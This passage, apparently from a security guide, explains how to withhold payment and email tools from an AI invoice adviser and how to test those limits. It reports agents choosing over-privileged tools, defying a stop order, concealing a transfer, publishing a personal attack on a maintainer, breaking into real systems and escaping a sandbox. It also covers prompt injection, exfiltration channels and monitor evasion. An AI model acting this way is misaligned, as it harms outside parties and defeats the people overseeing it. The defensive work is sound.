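| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32.9% | 29.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.4% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 87.1% |

The last two are small open-weight models, which a company might choose to keep its contracts private. They were also the most likely to use a tool that skips a check, which is a bad trait in a system that handles payments.

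Temporary failures account for most of the problem in the better models. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at once in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, about 1%. It chose one in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool, and in another 35 after trying two. That makes 53 cases, more than ten times as many as when it had met no failure. A builder who tests an agent only while every tool works would therefore see very little of this behaviour. If the bank's lookup service went down for an hour, the agent might turn to a more powerful tool.

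Yang and colleagues also added security rules to the prompt, telling the models to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same privilege level before going higher. This reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened as the low-privilege tools kept failing. General safety training did not reliably reduce these choices either. One method taught two small models to refuse far more harmful requests, yet over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing them from 64.9% to 27.0% in Qwen3-8B.

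ToolPrivBench tested the prompt on only three small Qwen models, and developers have since released newer models. A stronger model might follow the same rules more faithfully. Even so, the results support leaving out particular tools. In every scenario a narrower tool was enough, so a builder could have removed the three powerful ones without making any task impossible. Real tasks are seldom this simple, and a builder often can't tell in advance which tool will be enough.

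### Actions nobody can take back

Suppose the adviser wrongly concludes that the company owes a supplier twice for the same delivery. If it can only recommend payment, the clerk may notice the duplicate and lose only a few minutes. If it can pay, the same error sends the money to the supplier before anyone checks, and the company usually needs the supplier's cooperation to get it back.

When a model recommends an action instead of taking it, a person has some time to find a mistake. Clerks make mistakes too, such as paying an invoice twice, but the delay is useful if they sometimes catch the model's errors, even if they are no more accurate overall. Software also works fast enough to repeat an error many times before anyone reacts, as Yue found with her inbox.

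*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated run in which GPT-5.5 sent notices to investors before finding out that it should have waited. The agent was working on the laptop of Marcus, the fictional founder of a start-up that was closing down. Marcus asked it to tell the investors that they would share $180,000. The agent found the investor list, checked the names against the company's documents and sent notices to all eleven investors. It then opened a folder containing a note from the lawyer, who had told Marcus to send nothing until she approved the figure. The folder also contained a record of a $35,000 transfer to Marcus. When an investor asked why the total looked low, the agent drafted a friendly reply that didn't mention the transfer.

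In another run of the same scenario, the agent acted against Marcus. It sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud and reported it to the lawyer over Slack, a workplace chat service. Marcus told the agent to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors not to rely on the notice. Lynch and colleagues think the agent should have refused to help any further, though many people would sympathise with what it did. They point out that it had taken an irreversible step based on private information and could have been wrong about its user's guilt. Without email or chat tools, the agent could still have refused and told Marcus why, but it could not have sent the misleading notices or the warning.

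Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, and they did not measure how often models sent the notices or the warnings. They also mention a real case in which a human maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected a change offered by an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent's owner could delete such a post but could not make people forget it.

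This argument is strong for payments and for messages to outsiders. It is weaker for web searches, which usually have no effect beyond revealing the adviser's query to the search company. Waiting for a person can also do permanent damage, for example when an early-payment discount expires while the clerk is on holiday. The argument is therefore strongest when an action is hard to reverse and a delay of a few hours would do little harm.

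### Who is responsible when software acts

Withholding payment tools makes it easier to establish who is responsible for a payment. When the clerk pays an invoice on the bank's website, the bank records who paid and when, and the company can ask the clerk what they had read and why they agreed. If the AI adviser pays instead, the record shows that the company's software sent the money. The clerk who set it running, the builder who gave it the tool and the developer who trained the model can then each blame the others.

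Some laws fit cases like the false tip badly. The Indian Express notes that knowingly making a false report to the police is an offence in Pennsylvania, but the law applies to "a person" who knows they have no information about what they are reporting. The model is not a person, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until September. If an employee had read the model's draft and submitted it, investigators could at least have asked what that employee knew.

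A company still has some duties when no person is guilty. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify the parties their models affect and to deal with such incidents. That duty falls on the developer. A business that buys a model and connects it to its bank account must work out how responsibility is divided under its contracts and ordinary law.

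In some fields the law already treats advice differently from action. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

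Article 22 protects individuals, so a supplier that is a limited company cannot invoke it against the invoice adviser. A self-employed plumber might be able to, if the adviser withheld payment automatically and the loss affected him seriously enough. Article 22 would normally not apply if the clerk genuinely reviews the case and makes the decision.

An organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 by calling its output a recommendation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. Lenders decided whether to grant the loans, but the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The output of a system with no tools for acting can therefore count as an automated decision if the people who receive it nearly always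 follow it.

American medical law draws a similar line. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted certain decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
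- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines;
- it supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that suggests a drug to a doctor and shows its reasons can meet these conditions, but one that sets the dose on a pump cannot, because it acts on the patient without making a recommendation to a professional. The FDA has since relaxed its 2022 guidance, which treated software that gives a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

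The GDPR and the FDA's exemption both depend on whether a person is in a position to judge the advice, so a builder does not comply with either just by removing the payment tool. Removing it does ensure that a person carries out every payment, and it leaves a record of who that person was.

One objection is that a named person may just be a convenient one to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A clerk who has to approve three hundred recommendations in an afternoon could easily end up in that position, because the company would know who had paid a false invoice even though the clerk never had time to read it.

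## How is a tool removed so that the model cannot reach the same effect another way?

The clerk controls payments only if the adviser has no other way to make one. Suppose the builder deletes the payment tool but lets the adviser run programs on a computer where someone has saved the bank login. The adviser can then write a program that makes a payment. The builder therefore has to first identify the effects to prevent, such as money leaving the account or contract prices leaving the company, and then close every route to them.

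Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, found that one programming agent could still produce five of ten effects through the shell after all the tools named for each effect were removed. The agent compiled the inventory of its own tools, so the proportion means little for other systems, but any general-purpose tool can stand in for several narrow ones.

### Five layers between the model and the outside world

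A builder can block a capability at five layers: the list of tools the model receives, the software's check on each call, the credentials the system holds, the permissions of connected systems, and the outbound network connection. An attack or a mistake that gets past one layer can still fail at the next.

A model with no email tool in its tool list is unlikely to send an email through an ordinary misjudgement. But some agents load more tools while they work. In Takashita's inventory, only 30% of the agent's tools were visible at the start of a session, so a builder who checks the list only then may miss most of them.

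The **call check** matters when the model requests a tool that is not on its list, perhaps because a poisoned letter named one. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a related check on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The agent kept all its tools, but the software rejected any call that would change data until a verification step had succeeded. None of 467 such calls went through too early, compared with 4.3% without the rule. That is expected of a rule in ordinary code, but the rule also left task success about the same, at 49.0% compared with 46.2% without it. A design that moved the agent through fixed phases, each with its own permitted actions, let 4.4% of such calls through too early and succeeded on only 20.0% of tasks.

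A check that rejects calls to a disabled tool is weaker than deleting the tool's function. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) describes an example from Pi, a program for running agents, in which a disabled tool stays registered and works again once something re-enables it. If the builder disables the adviser's email function this way, anyone who can change the setting can restore it, and so can the model if it can edit its own configuration.

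**Credentials** are the next obstacle if a call gets past the check or the model reaches a service through another program. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, advises giving every agent its own identity. An agent that borrows an employee's login can reach everything the employee can, and the logs don't show which of them acted. An adviser running under the clerk's login could pay invoices even if its tool list included no payment tool.

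Some builders keep passwords away from the model by storing them in a proxy, a separate program that adds the password to each request. The model then cannot leak the password, but it can still use the account. Thakker calls a proxy that does this for every request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He also warns that temporary credentials protect little if the token for renewing them is stored beside them.

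**Permissions in connected systems** limit the damage when the adviser has a working login. Thakker gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets. It can read the whole queue but change only a ticket's routing and labels. He wants the connected systems to enforce these limits, so that they hold even if the agent gets round its own rules. The invoice adviser needs a login that can only read the accounting records. If the accounting system offers no such login, the company could give the adviser a nightly copy of the records.

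**Outbound network access** is the last layer. It matters when the model has found private data and is running something that tries to send it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists five conditions for theft by a model with a hidden malicious tendency: access to a secret, a trigger for the behaviour, authority to propose or carry out an action, an allowed path out, and someone who can receive the result. As with Willison's trifecta, closing the path out is enough to stop the theft. Builders have to check that it is closed, because isolation is off by default in one agent program the paper examines.

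Thakker would start every agent with no network access and then permit exact hosts, using a firewall the agent cannot edit. He concedes that a request to a permitted host can still carry private data in its web address. The adviser also needs at least one open connection if its model runs on a provider's servers, and the researchers who attacked Claude Cowork sent files out through that kind of connection. A company that runs the model on its own machines can close that connection.

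In the invoice adviser, the layers could look like this:

| Layer | Setting | What it stops if the layers above fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Read, search, calculate and draft only | The model emailing or paying through an ordinary misjudgement |
| Call check | Rejects every other name; the code contains no function for sending or paying | A request for "send_email" that a poisoned letter prompted |
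| Credentials | The adviser's own login for the records; none for the bank or the mail system | A program that tries to log in to the bank |
| Permissions in connected systems | Read-only in the accounting system | An attempt to approve an invoice with the adviser's own login |
| Outbound network | Closed, except to the model's provider | Contract prices going to any other server |

The layers back each other up only if they fail independently. If the bank password is stored in a file on the adviser's machine, a single shell tool left available by mistake gets past both the call check and the credentials layer.

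### Why a missing tool is stronger than an instruction

Suppose the builder leaves the email tool in place and relies on the model to refuse, and 5% of attacks succeed anyway. If each attack has the same 5% chance regardless of what happened to the others, the chance that 20 attacks all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one succeeds about 64% of the time.

Real attempts are not fully independent, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's tests of a 2025 model, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and more than 99% for 100. The formula overstates the danger here, but it can also understate it, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance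 on the next attempt.

A single attempt is much less likely to succeed against newer models. Schneier quotes a rate of 0.2% for Claude Opus 5. At that rate, an attacker would need about 350 independent attempts for an even chance of success. One supplier could hardly send that many poisoned invoices unnoticed, so a good model does give the company a lot of protection.

Even a plain instruction can withstand thousands of attacks. The assistant that withstood some 6,000 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Willison reproduces the short set of rules in its prompt, which barred it from revealing credentials, running commands or sending data out because of anything in an email. If the attempts were independent and equally strong, 6,000 failures would put the true success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence (3 ÷ 6,000). But that estimate applies only to the people who happened to attack, and a more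 skilled attacker may succeed more often.

Without an email tool, the adviser cannot send an email however many times it is asked, unless the builder has overlooked another route. Such a route is a serious fault because an attacker who finds it can use it every time, but an engineer can find it by inspecting the code or settings and fix it for good. Nobody can yet inspect a model and list the sentences that would make it break its instructions. Instructions can also fail with no attacker involved, as when the models in ToolPrivBench turned to more powerful tools despite a prompt that told them not to.

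### Ways out that do not look like sending

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, then a computer scientist at Xerox, gave that name to the problem of ensuring that a borrowed program passes none of a customer's private data to the program's owner. A language model that follows an injected instruction can leak data in much the same way, though usually to an outsider rather than to the model's owner.

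Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds. A program can use storage, by writing something that an outsider reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, which is an output it is supposed to produce. Or it can use a covert channel, which is something not intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer. His examples came from the shared computers of the time, but most indirect channels in a modern assistant fit the same scheme.

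*Code execution* is the widest of them, because a program can do the work of almost any missing tool if the network is open. The adviser's calculator avoids this by doing only arithmetic. A builder who needs real code execution can run it in an isolated environment with no network and no stored passwords. Builders can easily leave two gaps when blocking network access. Looking up the name of an internet host can carry data out, so blocking web pages alone is not enough. Code also often needs to install software packages, so builders tend to permit the large public package sites. Thakker told Help Net Security that most lists of permitted hosts fail here, and he recommends an internal store of packages instead.

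EchoLeak leaked data through images loaded from the web, and lists of approved sites failed to block this route at both Microsoft and Salesforce. The adviser's screen doesn't need outside images, so the simplest solution is not to load any.

*Clickable links* can leak data when the clerk clicks them, and some programs fetch links automatically to show a preview. The adviser can display web addresses as plain text and link only to the company's own records.

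*Shared documents* are storage in Lampson's sense. One of his first examples was a program that writes data to a file in its owner's directory, where the owner collects it later. If the adviser saved its notes in a folder shared with a supplier, the supplier could read them without the adviser sending anything. Only staff should be able to open the adviser's output folder, and the adviser should not be able to change who has access.

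*Write access in connected apps* is harder to judge, because a small change may notify people outside the company. For example, adding a supplier to a calendar entry sends an invitation. Many apps now connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models. It lets the app's maker label a tool "read-only" or "destructive", but treats these labels as hints. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a census of 98,291 tools in which the labels were common but too coarse to show what a call does outside the system. A builder has to find out what each tool changes and who can see the change.

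*Other agents* may have the tools that the adviser lacks. If the adviser can hand a task to an assistant that sends email, it can send email through that assistant. Lampson's rule was that when a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. The tools withheld from the adviser must therefore also be withheld from every agent it can call and from any agent that later reads its notes.

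Lampson also required a confined program to have no memory between calls, since it could otherwise store data and hand it over later. An assistant's memory can also preserve an injected instruction. Thakker points out that ending a hijacked session does not help much if the agent has already written the attacker's instruction into its memory or a reply template, because the next session will pick it up.

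Builders also need to monitor network traffic. *Silent Egress* (2026) judged leaks by the traffic leaving the system, because an agent can send data out through a tool call while its on-screen answer looks normal.

### Why returning any output leaves a channel

Lampson considered stopping every leak by forbidding a confined program to call any other program. He rejected this rule as impractical, because even ordinary requests to the operating system can pass information. A useful program must also return something. In his example, the service sends its owner a bill, and the owner can read information from the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eliminating the leak takes much more drastic measures.

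The adviser's recommendation is its equivalent of the bill. A supplier eventually sees whether the company has paid, queried or held an invoice, and a hijacked model could in principle choose among the three to signal something else it had read. Three options carry at most about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), so ten invoices could carry about 16 bits, or two characters of ordinary text, if the clerk accepted all the odd recommendations. How quickly the company pays could carry a little more, through a covert channel.

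A draft letter is a far wider channel, because a page of free text could hold a whole price list. A clerk who copies the draft into an email without reading it sends whatever the model put there. Lampson's remedy was "masking", in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. He compared it to a purchase order, where the buyer works out the bill in advance from the seller's published terms. The adviser's builder could similarly let the model pick one of several standard letters while ordinary software fills in the invoice number and amount. The letters would be stiffer, and the clerk would still have to write the unusual ones.

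Scanning the draft for secrets is a weaker remedy. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes two common controls, which restrict where a message may go and check it for recognisable secrets. A model can get past both by disguising the data in a message to a permitted recipient. The problem is worst with images and sound, which have more room to hide data, so limiting the adviser to plain text reduces it.

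How far to go depends on how much efficiency is lost by closing each channel. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply to Lampson by Lipner, who thought that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel brought "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage should limit how much the covert channels can carry. This seems sensible for an invoice adviser, because a web request could send all the contract prices at once, while a two-character signal is hardly worth blocking. A company holding encryption keys might instead keep them out of the adviser's reach altogether, because they are short and valuable.

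### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies several of these restrictions to ChatGPT, a mass-market product. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI meant it for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. On 4 June the company began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reports that the extension included users of the free plan.

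OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, describes these changes:

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only; results may be limited, missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in regular answers or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep research, which writes long reports from many web sources | Disabled |
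| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Disabled |
| Canvas, a workspace for editing text and code | Users cannot let code made there access the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse; it can still analyse files that users upload |
| Apps, on personal and self-managed business accounts | No live access to outside services and no write actions where these conflict with the mode's protections; personal-finance and shopping-agent features unavailable |

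The change to browsing shows how a builder can keep part of a tool while closing its outbound channel. ChatGPT reads a copy of the page that OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI says no live request leaves the network it controls, so an attacker's server never receives the web address or any private data in it. The stored page can still contain a prompt injection, and it may be out of date. An adviser that checked a supplier against a stored copy of the company register could miss that the supplier closed last week.

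Willison (2026) approves of the design because the blocks work the same way every time and do not depend on the decision of an AI model, which an attacker could mislead. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Lockdown Mode gives organisations with managed workspaces less automatic protection for connected apps. It does not switch off every app, because some essential work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI sorts these apps and actions into two tiers of risk.

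- *High risk, not recommended:* reading or writing through any app the organisation does not trust, and writing through a trusted app when many people, or unknown people, could see the result.
- *Medium risk, to be used with caution:* searching material that administrators have already indexed, reading through a trusted app, and writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result.

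The tiers depend on who can observe an action. Posting a note in a channel that suppliers can read would be high risk, even in the company's own app. Reading through a trusted app is safer than writing because it leaves nothing for an outsider to see, but it can supply private data that an attacker wants to send out by another route. OpenAI also warns that searching an index can bring up sensitive material, even when it avoids a live request to the outside service.

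Lockdown Mode leaves several other things unchanged, including ChatGPT's memory, file uploads and users' ability to share a conversation. Users can switch the mode off for a single chat. Given Lampson's rule about memory, this combination may be a weakness, because an injected instruction that entered the memory during a protected chat might still be there in a later chat with the protection off.

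Lockdown Mode also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex has its own internet access settings, including a list of permitted domains and request types, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". An organisation that puts its staff in Lockdown Mode therefore has to restrict Codex separately.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode acts on the last step of an attack, when data would leave. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls it a "band-aid" for that reason, but blocking data theft is valuable even if the injection succeeds. OpenAI says that the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported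 that a weakness in another ChatGPT feature had made it possible to bypass the mode, and that OpenAI had fixed the weakness on 18 September.

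## How do testers find out whether the restriction works?

Suppose the company has removed the email tool from its invoice adviser. An engineer can check that the tool is gone by inspecting the system and trying to use the tool. Testers have to attack a working copy of the whole system to find out whether the adviser can still leak data or cause a payment.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send email on its own, so a search for an email tool would have found nothing, yet the EchoLeak attack extracted company data through an image. An advisory system could also pass every attack test because its model refused the requests, even though the email function was still in the code. If the company later switched to a model that refused less often, the same attacks might succeed.

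### Checking that the tool is gone

Testers can run four checks on a copy of the adviser that has the same settings but invented records.

1. *Take an inventory.* The tester lists every tool the model receives, every function the software can run, every password or access token the adviser could read, and every app or other agent it can reach. The list should come from the code and settings, since a model asked to name its own tools may leave some out. The tester repeats the inventory partway through a long session, because some agents load more tools as they work. Anything missing from the approved list counts as a failure, even if nobody can think of a way to misuse it.
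2. *Request the missing tools.* The tester sends the software a request for "send_email" in the form the model would use, without involving the model. If the tester asked the model to send an email instead, it might decline, and the test would pass even though the function still worked. The software should return an error, and no message should reach the test address. The tester does the same for webhooks, web pages and payments. Then the tester uses the adviser's own login to try to change a dummy invoice in a test version of the accounting system, which should also fail.
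3. *Try to connect out.* From the machine that runs the adviser, the tester tries to reach a server the company controls, by opening a page, by looking up a host name and by having the adviser's screen load an image. The server should record nothing. Before this, the tester opens the connection on purpose and confirms that the server does record a visit, because otherwise a mistyped address would look the same as a closed network.
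4. *Plant marked data.* The tester adds a contract with a fictional supplier whose prices and reference numbers appear nowhere else, and staff use the copy normally for a few days. The tester then searches outgoing traffic, mail logs and shared folders for those numbers. This can reveal routes that nobody thought to list, though a search for the exact numbers misses data that the model has reworded or encoded.

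Most of this testing does not depend on how the model behaves, so an engineer can automate it and repeat it after every change. Repeating it matters because an update to a connected app could add a tool that nobody at the company requested.

### Anthropic's offline tests that were online

Four incidents at Anthropic show what can happen when nobody checks whether the connection is really blocked. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must retrieve secret text from a target computer. All four prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. According to Anthropic, Claude models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one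 outside partner built all four evaluations, and sees a problem in how companies obtain their tests.

The models could not reliably tell whether they were online. An internal research model checked at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, while it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic at first treated such statements as evidence of what the models believed, but later said it should not have made such strong claims based on them. A tester therefore learns little by asking a model whether it is offline. One attempt to reach an outside server before each run would have exposed the open connection.

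Finding the incidents afterwards took far more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, and it reported three incidents on 30 July 2026. To save time, it had used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also been online. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a research organisation that has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. They included a fourth incident, from January.

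Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This result is reassuring, but a model did the second stage of the review, and the model under investigation can mislead another model that reads its transcripts. Anthropic tested monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run. The monitors caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and the harm was not real. A company that reviews its adviser's past behaviour should therefore start from network logs, which record a connection whatever the model wrote about it.

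Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to allow only the connection to the model's own service, keep that service's keys outside the environment, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape beforehand, with the internet off and people watching closely, ideally inside a second isolated environment.

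Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Such claims can turn out to be false, and Anthropic thinks one that did may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it saw were real. The same advice would suit the adviser's prompt. If somebody restores the email tool by mistake, "Do not contact suppliers" still applies, but "You cannot contact suppliers" becomes false.

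Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to carry out a cyberattack. An invoice adviser does much less dangerous work, but a configuration mistake is just as possible in an office, and the person who made it is unlikely to notice if the prompt and the model's output both describe everything as offline. Testers also have to monitor the connection during a run, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face.

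Some tests should give the adviser a task it cannot finish. Anthropic advises outside testers to confirm that an exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it. That behaviour is worth provoking, in a closed copy of the system, when the aim is to test a restriction. Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation. To test the adviser in this way, testers can give it an invoice whose contract is missing and record every tool the model requests, including any the software refuses to run.

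### Attack tests and AgentDojo

To test the adviser as a whole, testers load poisoned invoices into the copy, ask the questions a clerk would ask, and record whether the attacker gets what they want. The copy should have the adviser's working tools, as the models did in the GrantBox tests of March 2026, because a simplified imitation of a tool may lack the feature that leaks. Testers also need to record whether the adviser completes its tasks, since an adviser that did nothing would otherwise pass.

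*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a still widely used test that measures both. It has four simulated environments, each with its own tools, ordinary user tasks and attacker goals. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
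| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car hire) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (transfers, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. An attacker might want the agent to send as much money as possible to their own account. Testers put the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email or on a web page.

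Ordinary code does the scoring, by comparing the state of the environment before and after the run. It checks, for example, whether money moved and to which account. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three figures:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack;
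- the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task correctly and does nothing harmful;
- the share of attack cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

A tester needs to know how many ordinary tasks a model completes as well as its attack success rate, because a model can have a low rate simply because it is weak. In the 2024 results, Command R+ had the lowest rate, about 1%, but it completed only 25% of the user tasks when there was no attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 78%, and attacks on it succeeded 34% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when an injection has taken them over.

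### The tool filter

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested several defences on GPT-4o, and one of them, the tool filter, resembles an exclusion. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model sees the user's request and the full list of tools, and selects the tools it needs. The software withholds the rest for that task. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the model can select the tool that reads email and no others. The agent then can't follow a hidden instruction to forward a message, because it no longer has a tool for sending one.

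| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking outside text and telling the model to ignore instructions in it | 72.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Detector that stops the agent if it finds an injection | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
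| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |

The filter cut attack success from 57.7% to 6.8% (the paper's main text gives 7.5%). Task completion was slightly higher with the filter, but the margins of error overlap, so the filter may have made no difference. The detector stopped nearly as many attacks, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Testers who recorded only attack success would have rated the filter and the detector about equal.

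The filter worked well because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. In 17% of cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill can use the same payment tool to pay the attacker. Attacks succeeded in 6.8% of all cases, so even if every success fell within that 17%, only about 40% of the attacks there succeeded (6.8 ÷ 17). The filter's good score was therefore probably due partly to weak attacks, and a better attacker could do more damage with the tools the filter allows.

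The filter also fails when the agent cannot choose its tools in advance, for instance because the next step depends on a document it has not yet read. Debenedetti and colleagues add that in a long conversation, an injected instruction could tell the agent to wait until the user asks for something that requires the tool the attacker needs. AgentDojo did not test this, because it gave the agent only one task at a time.

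The invoice adviser avoids both problems because its builder chose its tools once, and no request from the clerk can unlock a payment tool. But it keeps old invoices in its index, so it may retrieve a poisoned one weeks later while answering an unrelated question. Testers should therefore load a poisoned invoice, ask a long series of questions, and check what the adviser did after each one.

### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

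AgentDojo has grown since 2024. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) count more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal. Researchers also use it to compare models, including 13 from six providers in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). Debenedetti and colleagues meant others to keep adding new attacks, because they thought it extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack. But many developers have tested their defences only against the attacks that came with AgentDojo.

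CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how misleading it can be to test only known attacks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

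A defence may have the same weakness as a model. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt automatically to the system they face. The table gives attack success for four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini. The first three are filters that scan material before the agent acts on it. The fourth, DRIFT, mainly limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request.

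| Defence | AgentDojo's standard attack | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard stopped every standard attack but let through more than a quarter of the adapted ones. A filter can get a perfect score just by recognising the wording of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study of 12 published defences that Willison summarised.

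A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence tested on it would have looked excellent. Testers can check for this by running the same attacks on a copy of the adviser that still has its email tool. If those attacks also fail, testers can't tell from the results whether removing the tool helped.

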